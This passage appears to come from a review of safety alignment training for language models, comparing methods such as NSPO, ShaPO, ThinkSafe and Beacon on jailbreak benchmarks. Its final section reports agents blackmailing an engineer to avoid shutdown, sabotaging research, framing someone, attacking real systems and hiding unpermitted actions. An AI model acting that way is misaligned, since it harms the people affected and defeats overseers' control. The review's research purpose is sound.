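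MoCAN did much less damage. Its rates stayed within one percentage point of the starting model's in 12 of the 14 comparisons, and Llama's GSM8K accuracy hardly changed. But such small changes in the rates also mean that MoCAN made the models little safer. PeCAN cut Llama's rate on SORRY-Bench by 21 points but raised Qwen's by more than 3, so a gain on one model does not reliably predict a gain on another.

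Plain DPO on the safety labels sets no limit, yet it did about as well as MoCAN on Qwen and better on Llama. But it also reduced ability, with Llama's GSM8K accuracy falling to 62.6%.

### What the null-space constraint protects

NSPO had the lowest rate in most columns. The "constrained" in its name refers to preserving the model's existing abilities, not to a limit on harm.

Each layer of a language model multiplies an input vector by a matrix of weights, W. Niu and colleagues ran 1,000 general prompts (common sense, maths and code) through the starting model and collected the layer's input vectors as the columns of a matrix K. If training changes the weights by Δ, the layer's outputs on these prompts stay the same whenever:

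ΔK = 0, because then (W + Δ)K = WK

NSPO enforces this by removing from each safety gradient the part that would affect general inputs. Suppose input vectors have two components and general prompts use only the first. A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) then becomes (0, 0.4). A full step along the new gradient leaves the output for a general input of (1, 0) unchanged but shifts the output for a harmful prompt with input (1, 2) by 0.8.

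In a real model, general prompts use every direction at least slightly. NSPO therefore treats a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in KKᵀ, which measures how much those prompts use it, is below 0.0005. This threshold makes the protection approximate and is another setting to tune. Raising it or collecting fewer general prompts leaves more directions for safety training but reduces general ability.

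The constraint probably explains why NSPO's models kept their ability, but not why they became so safe. When the researchers removed both the constraint and the KL penalty, the models still became much safer but lost ability. With the usual KL penalty, ability recovered and much of the safety gain disappeared. The safety therefore seems to come mainly from the rest of the method, which samples fresh responses and uses Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter safety classifier, to reward them. The Safe RLHF and DPO baselines learned from the dataset's labels, so NSPO also had the advantage of better feedback in the comparison.

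A model that refused everything would score 0% on all seven safety tests. The general ability tests would expose such a model, but they would not detect one that refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### New attack prompts for CS-RLHF

Pandit and colleagues trained a model with CS-RLHF, which enforces a limit on the average cost through a fixed penalty. The model gave 14 unsafe responses to 120 attack prompts it had not seen, compared with 98 for Safe RLHF.

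The scores came from CS-RLHF's own cost model, which had also guided its training. In the earlier expert check, about 6% of the CS-RLHF responses that this cost model accepted were unsafe. At the same error rate, another 7 of the 106 accepted responses to the attack prompts would be unsafe, bringing the total to about 21. The error rate could well be higher on attacks, but a few such mistakes would not explain the gap between 14 and 98.

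A model that meets its cost limit on ordinary prompts can still break it under attack. If the cost model classes a response as unsafe at a cost of 0.5 or above, and no cost is negative, the 14 unsafe responses among these 120 responses put the average cost at 0.058 or more, which would break a limit of 0.05.

The test prompts were new, but they may have used kinds of attack already in the cost model's training data. That data included attack prompts, and the test prompts came from the same project. In one test case, both models received a direct request for help with a financial crime. CS-RLHF's model replied that this was impossible and illegal, while Safe RLHF's model replied that it was illegal and then began to explain how to do it. Attacks unlike any in the training data would be a harder test.

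### Training on flat parts of the loss

Most attempts to make safety training more robust change the data. ShaPO, the method in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), instead adjusts how sensitive the trained model is to small changes in its parameters. It trains on safety preferences and sets no cost limit.

Suppose that two values of a parameter both give a loss of 0, but that moving the parameter by 0.1 raises the loss to 0.5 in one case and only 0.005 in the other. Ordinary training has no reason to favour the second. ShaPO minimises the worst loss within a small distance ρ:

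minimise over θ the max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε)

Each such update takes two passes. The first computes the gradient and moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The second computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original parameters. ShaPO moves only the 1% of neurons most closely aligned with a direction that separates safe from unsafe responses, so the rest of the model can still adapt.

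Yang and colleagues trained models on a version of PKU-SafeRLHF and tested them on four other benchmarks. Two automated judges, MD-Judge and a safety classifier from Nvidia, scored every response. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, with MD-Judge's figure first. Dr.DPO is a version of DPO that optimises for the worst case among datasets similar to its training data. ShaPO-T uses the usual preference pairs, and ShaPO-R uses preferences from a cost model released with Safe RLHF.

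| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | Do-Not-Answer | HarmBench | HH-RLHF | SaladBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.5% / 24.7% | 54.6% / 12.4% | 87.5% / 23.5% | 65.1% / 19.9% | 73.1% / 23.3% |
| DPO | 26.6% / 14.4% | 14.2% / 7.8% | 41.0% / 28.5% | 23.1% / 10.3% | 31.6% / 19.8% |
| Dr.DPO | 4.4% / 0.5% | 1.0% / 0.0% | 2.0% / 0.0% | 4.6% / 0.4% | 3.5% / 0.5% |
| ShaPO-T | 2.8% / 0.1% | 0.4% / 0.1% | 0.5% / 0.0% | 2.9% / 0.2% | 2.5% / 0.2% |
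| ShaPO-R | 1.1% / 0.1% | 0.5% / 0.0% | 0.5% / 0.0% | 1.9% / 0.1% | 1.1% / 0.1% |

On HarmBench, DPO more than halved the rate of harm as measured by MD-Judge but increased it as measured by Nvidia's classifier. Any attack success rate therefore depends heavily on which judge model is used.

DPO did better on Do-Not-Answer and HH-RLHF than on its training dataset but worse on HarmBench and SaladBench, so a single new benchmark is a poor test of whether safety carries over to unfamiliar prompts.

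ShaPO's contribution is small. With the ordinary DPO loss, adding it reduced the average rate across the four new benchmarks from 28.8% to 26.3% according to MD-Judge, and from 16.9% to 14.1% according to the other judge. Moving randomly chosen neurons instead made almost no difference. Replacing DPO with Dr.DPO reduced the same averages to 3.7% and 0.5%. The version of ShaPO-R in the table builds on Dr.DPO, so most of its success comes from Dr.DPO's better treatment of the data.

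The theory also gives limited support for the limits holding under attack, because it estimates how far the parameters could move before the model became unsafe, whereas an attacker changes only the prompt.

Yang and colleagues interpret the high win rates as a sign that their models are not overly cautious. But they define the win rate as a measure of safety, so a model that refused every request might also score well. With harm rates below 1%, the evaluation clearly still needs a test for excessive refusals.

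Choosing varied data may be a remedy that needs fewer resources. In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) selected 30,000 of 259,000 preference pairs so that their differences covered as many directions as possible in the model's internal space. They report that training on this subset kept most of the safety gains of the full data, in tests that included attacks found by automated search. This method also uses only preferences and sets no limit.

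### Leaving out a group or a type of attack

Benchmarks differ in many ways at once, so comparing results across them reveals little about which kind of novelty causes failures. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by removing one thing at a time from the training data. They built 43,961 attack prompts in English and Portuguese, each designed to make a model write hateful text about one of 16 minority groups. Every prompt uses one of four types of attack: role-play, unusual encodings or formats, a series of small steps, or a framing that presents the hateful claim as an exercise in logic.

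The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on preference pairs. In each pair, the rejected response was the model's own harmful answer and the preferred one was a refusal by Gemini. The training used no cost limit. Three large models judged the results by majority vote, which matched human judgements 91.3% of the time in English.

| Left out of training | Defence rate before | Defence rate after | Attacks that still worked |
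|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts about Native Americans | 0.32 | 0.73 | 27% |
| Attacks framed as exercises in logic | 0.06 | 0.39 | 61% |

The defence rate is the share of attacks that the model resists. Training removed about 60% of the failures on the unseen group but only 35% of those on the unseen type of attack. Both are real gains, but an attacker with a new method would still have succeeded more than half the time.

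The first test was also fairly easy because only the target group was new. The prompts came from the same generator as the training prompts, with the same scenarios and the same four types of attack. Each row covers a single held-out case on one small model, so other groups or attack types might give quite different results. Brito and colleagues included no harmless prompts and acknowledge that they could not measure excessive refusals.

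In their tests of 14 existing models, Qwen3-32B resisted 16% of the English attacks overall, but 31% of those aimed at Black people and only 7% of those aimed at people with mental disabilities. Training with a limit on the overall average could therefore improve that average without helping the worst-protected groups. Constrained training can use several multipliers at once, so a developer could set a separate limit for each group, provided that the cost model is equally accurate for all of them.

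The same pattern appeared in Portuguese, though the differences were smaller. Across the tested models, the defence rate for attacks on Black people was 12.3 points above average in English and 4.9 points above in Portuguese. For attacks on disabled people, it was 8.1 points below average in English and 4.1 points below in Portuguese. These figures describe existing models, not the one the researchers trained, so they show that protection is similarly uneven in both languages, but not whether new safety training in one language carries over to the other.

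### Online and offline training under attack

*THINKSAFE*, by Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), gives a direct comparison in which an offline method did no worse under attack than an online one, even though an offline method never sees the responses that the model learns to write during training. The experiments used reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and none of the methods had a cost limit.

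ThinkSafe first tells a frozen copy of the model that a harmful prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The copy writes its reasoning and a refusal, and it also answers harmless prompts without the extra instruction. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, filters out unsafe responses. The model then learns to imitate the remaining responses, with the extra instruction removed from the prompts.

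The instruction was essential. Lee and colleagues also tried sampling five ordinary responses to each prompt and keeping the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time passes this filter only 3% of the time. So the filter removes the prompts the model most needs to train on, and Qwen3-8B trained on what remained was slightly worse than the original.

ThinkSafe was compared with two online methods on Qwen3-0.6B. GRPO used the safety classifier's score as a reward. In on-policy self-distillation, the model wrote new responses throughout training, and a copy given the refusal instruction supplied the target probabilities. The safety score below averages the harmful-response rates on three benchmarks with the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts, so lower is better.

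| Training | Safety score | Reasoning accuracy | Hours, including data generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 45.0% | – |
| GRPO (online) | 37.0 | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| Self-distillation (online) | 28.9 | 45.7% | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe (offline) | 29.7 | 44.0% | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term (offline) | 26.4 | 45.5% | 3.5 |

The offline method matched or beat the online ones on safety in a fraction of the time. Llama Guard 3 filtered ThinkSafe's training data and judged which responses were harmful, but it also supplied GRPO's reward, so using it as the judge does not obviously favour either method. The model trained with ThinkSafe without the KL term was still far from safe, giving harmful responses to about 37% of the harmful prompts.

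A larger comparison gave mixed results. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with ThinkSafe on four bigger models. The next table shows the two parts of the safety score separately. The first figure in each cell is the average rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and the second is the rate of refusals on harmless prompts. Beacon is the paper's own method.

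| Model | Before training | GRPO (online) | ThinkSafe (offline) | Beacon (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% / 0.8% | 33.0% / 0.8% | 5.8% / 2.8% | 1.9% / 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% / 0.4% | 20.0% / 2.0% | 5.6% / 1.2% | 2.1% / 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9% / 1.2% | 30.8% / 6.4% | 39.2% / 0.4% | 21.5% / 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0% / 0.4% | 13.0% / 25.6% | 24.9% / 1.6% | 8.2% / 0.4% |

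ThinkSafe was much safer on the Qwen models, and GRPO was safer on the DeepSeek ones. A likely reason is that ThinkSafe relies on what the model has already learned about harm, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The DeepSeek models started with about twice the rate of harmful responses, so they had probably learned less about it. GRPO made the larger DeepSeek model safer than ThinkSafe did, but the GRPO version refused a quarter of the harmless prompts.

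Chen and colleagues trace GRPO's weakness to prompts on which the model is almost always unsafe, where many groups contain no safe response to favour. If each response is safe with probability p, a group of G responses contains both safe and unsafe ones with probability:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With p = 5% and G = 8, about 34% of groups contain at least one safe response, so the model learns nothing about safety from the other two-thirds. In a preliminary study, half of the groups of eight contained only unsafe responses. Developers often add a bonus for varied responses to encourage exploration, but on prompts where safe responses are this rare, it mostly produces more varied unsafe responses.

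Beacon adds a stored safe response for each harmful prompt and trains the model to imitate it alongside the usual GRPO update. It also applies the KL penalty only on harmless prompts, so the penalty no longer pulls the model back towards its old answers to harmful ones. This is a sensible way to handle the conflict Niu and colleagues found between the KL penalty and safety. The results favour mixing stored and fresh responses over using either alone, although Beacon changes several things at once. On HarmBench, its smaller DeepSeek model still gave harmful responses 30.9% of the time.

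Refusing more does not reliably make a model safer on new prompts. DirectRefusal, one of the methods that Lee and colleagues tested, trains a model to refuse harmful requests immediately, without reasoning about them. After this training, Qwen3-0.6B refused 83.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts but still gave harmful responses to 43.9% of the HarmBench requests. The model had apparently learned to react to surface features of prompts.

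### Agents and frontier models

The models in these experiments are small and only had to answer questions. The best evidence on larger models that act for themselves comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional situations in which a model uses tools to pursue a goal and has an opportunity to do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper is about alignment training in general and does not use a cost limit.

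At the time of Claude 4, almost all of Anthropic's training against harm consisted of conversations without tools. This worked well enough for chat but did not carry over to agents. Adding tool definitions to the same training conversations substantially reduced the agents' bad behaviour, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. A cost limit measured only on chat responses could miss the same problem, because it would average over prompts that never let the model take actions.

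Kutasov and colleagues then tried to fix the problem in Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misaligned behaviour across three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the test, with the model behaving well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with responses that explain the ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
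| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas, with reasons | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour in nearly identical situations helped surprisingly little, and adding the reasons for that behaviour helped far more. Training on conversations in which the model gave advice worked as well as training on the largest dataset, with one twenty-eighth of the text, although these conversations involved no tools and the user, not the model, faced the dilemma.

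Training on the advice data also improved the model's results on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour more than training on situations like the test, which improved them only a little. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on situations resembling the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

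Training on prompts that resemble the safety test can bring measured harm below the limit τ while leaving wider behaviour almost unchanged, so the test is no longer a useful warning. The quality of the responses also matters. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrites each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to 19%.

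The gains are large, but the scenarios are fictional and the experiments used older models. More recently, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training frequently fails to generalise, and that attempts to shape Claude's character may affect only a narrow range of situations. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

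Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly. A cost model that reads only the text would have less information to work with, particularly when each of an agent's messages looks harmless on its own.
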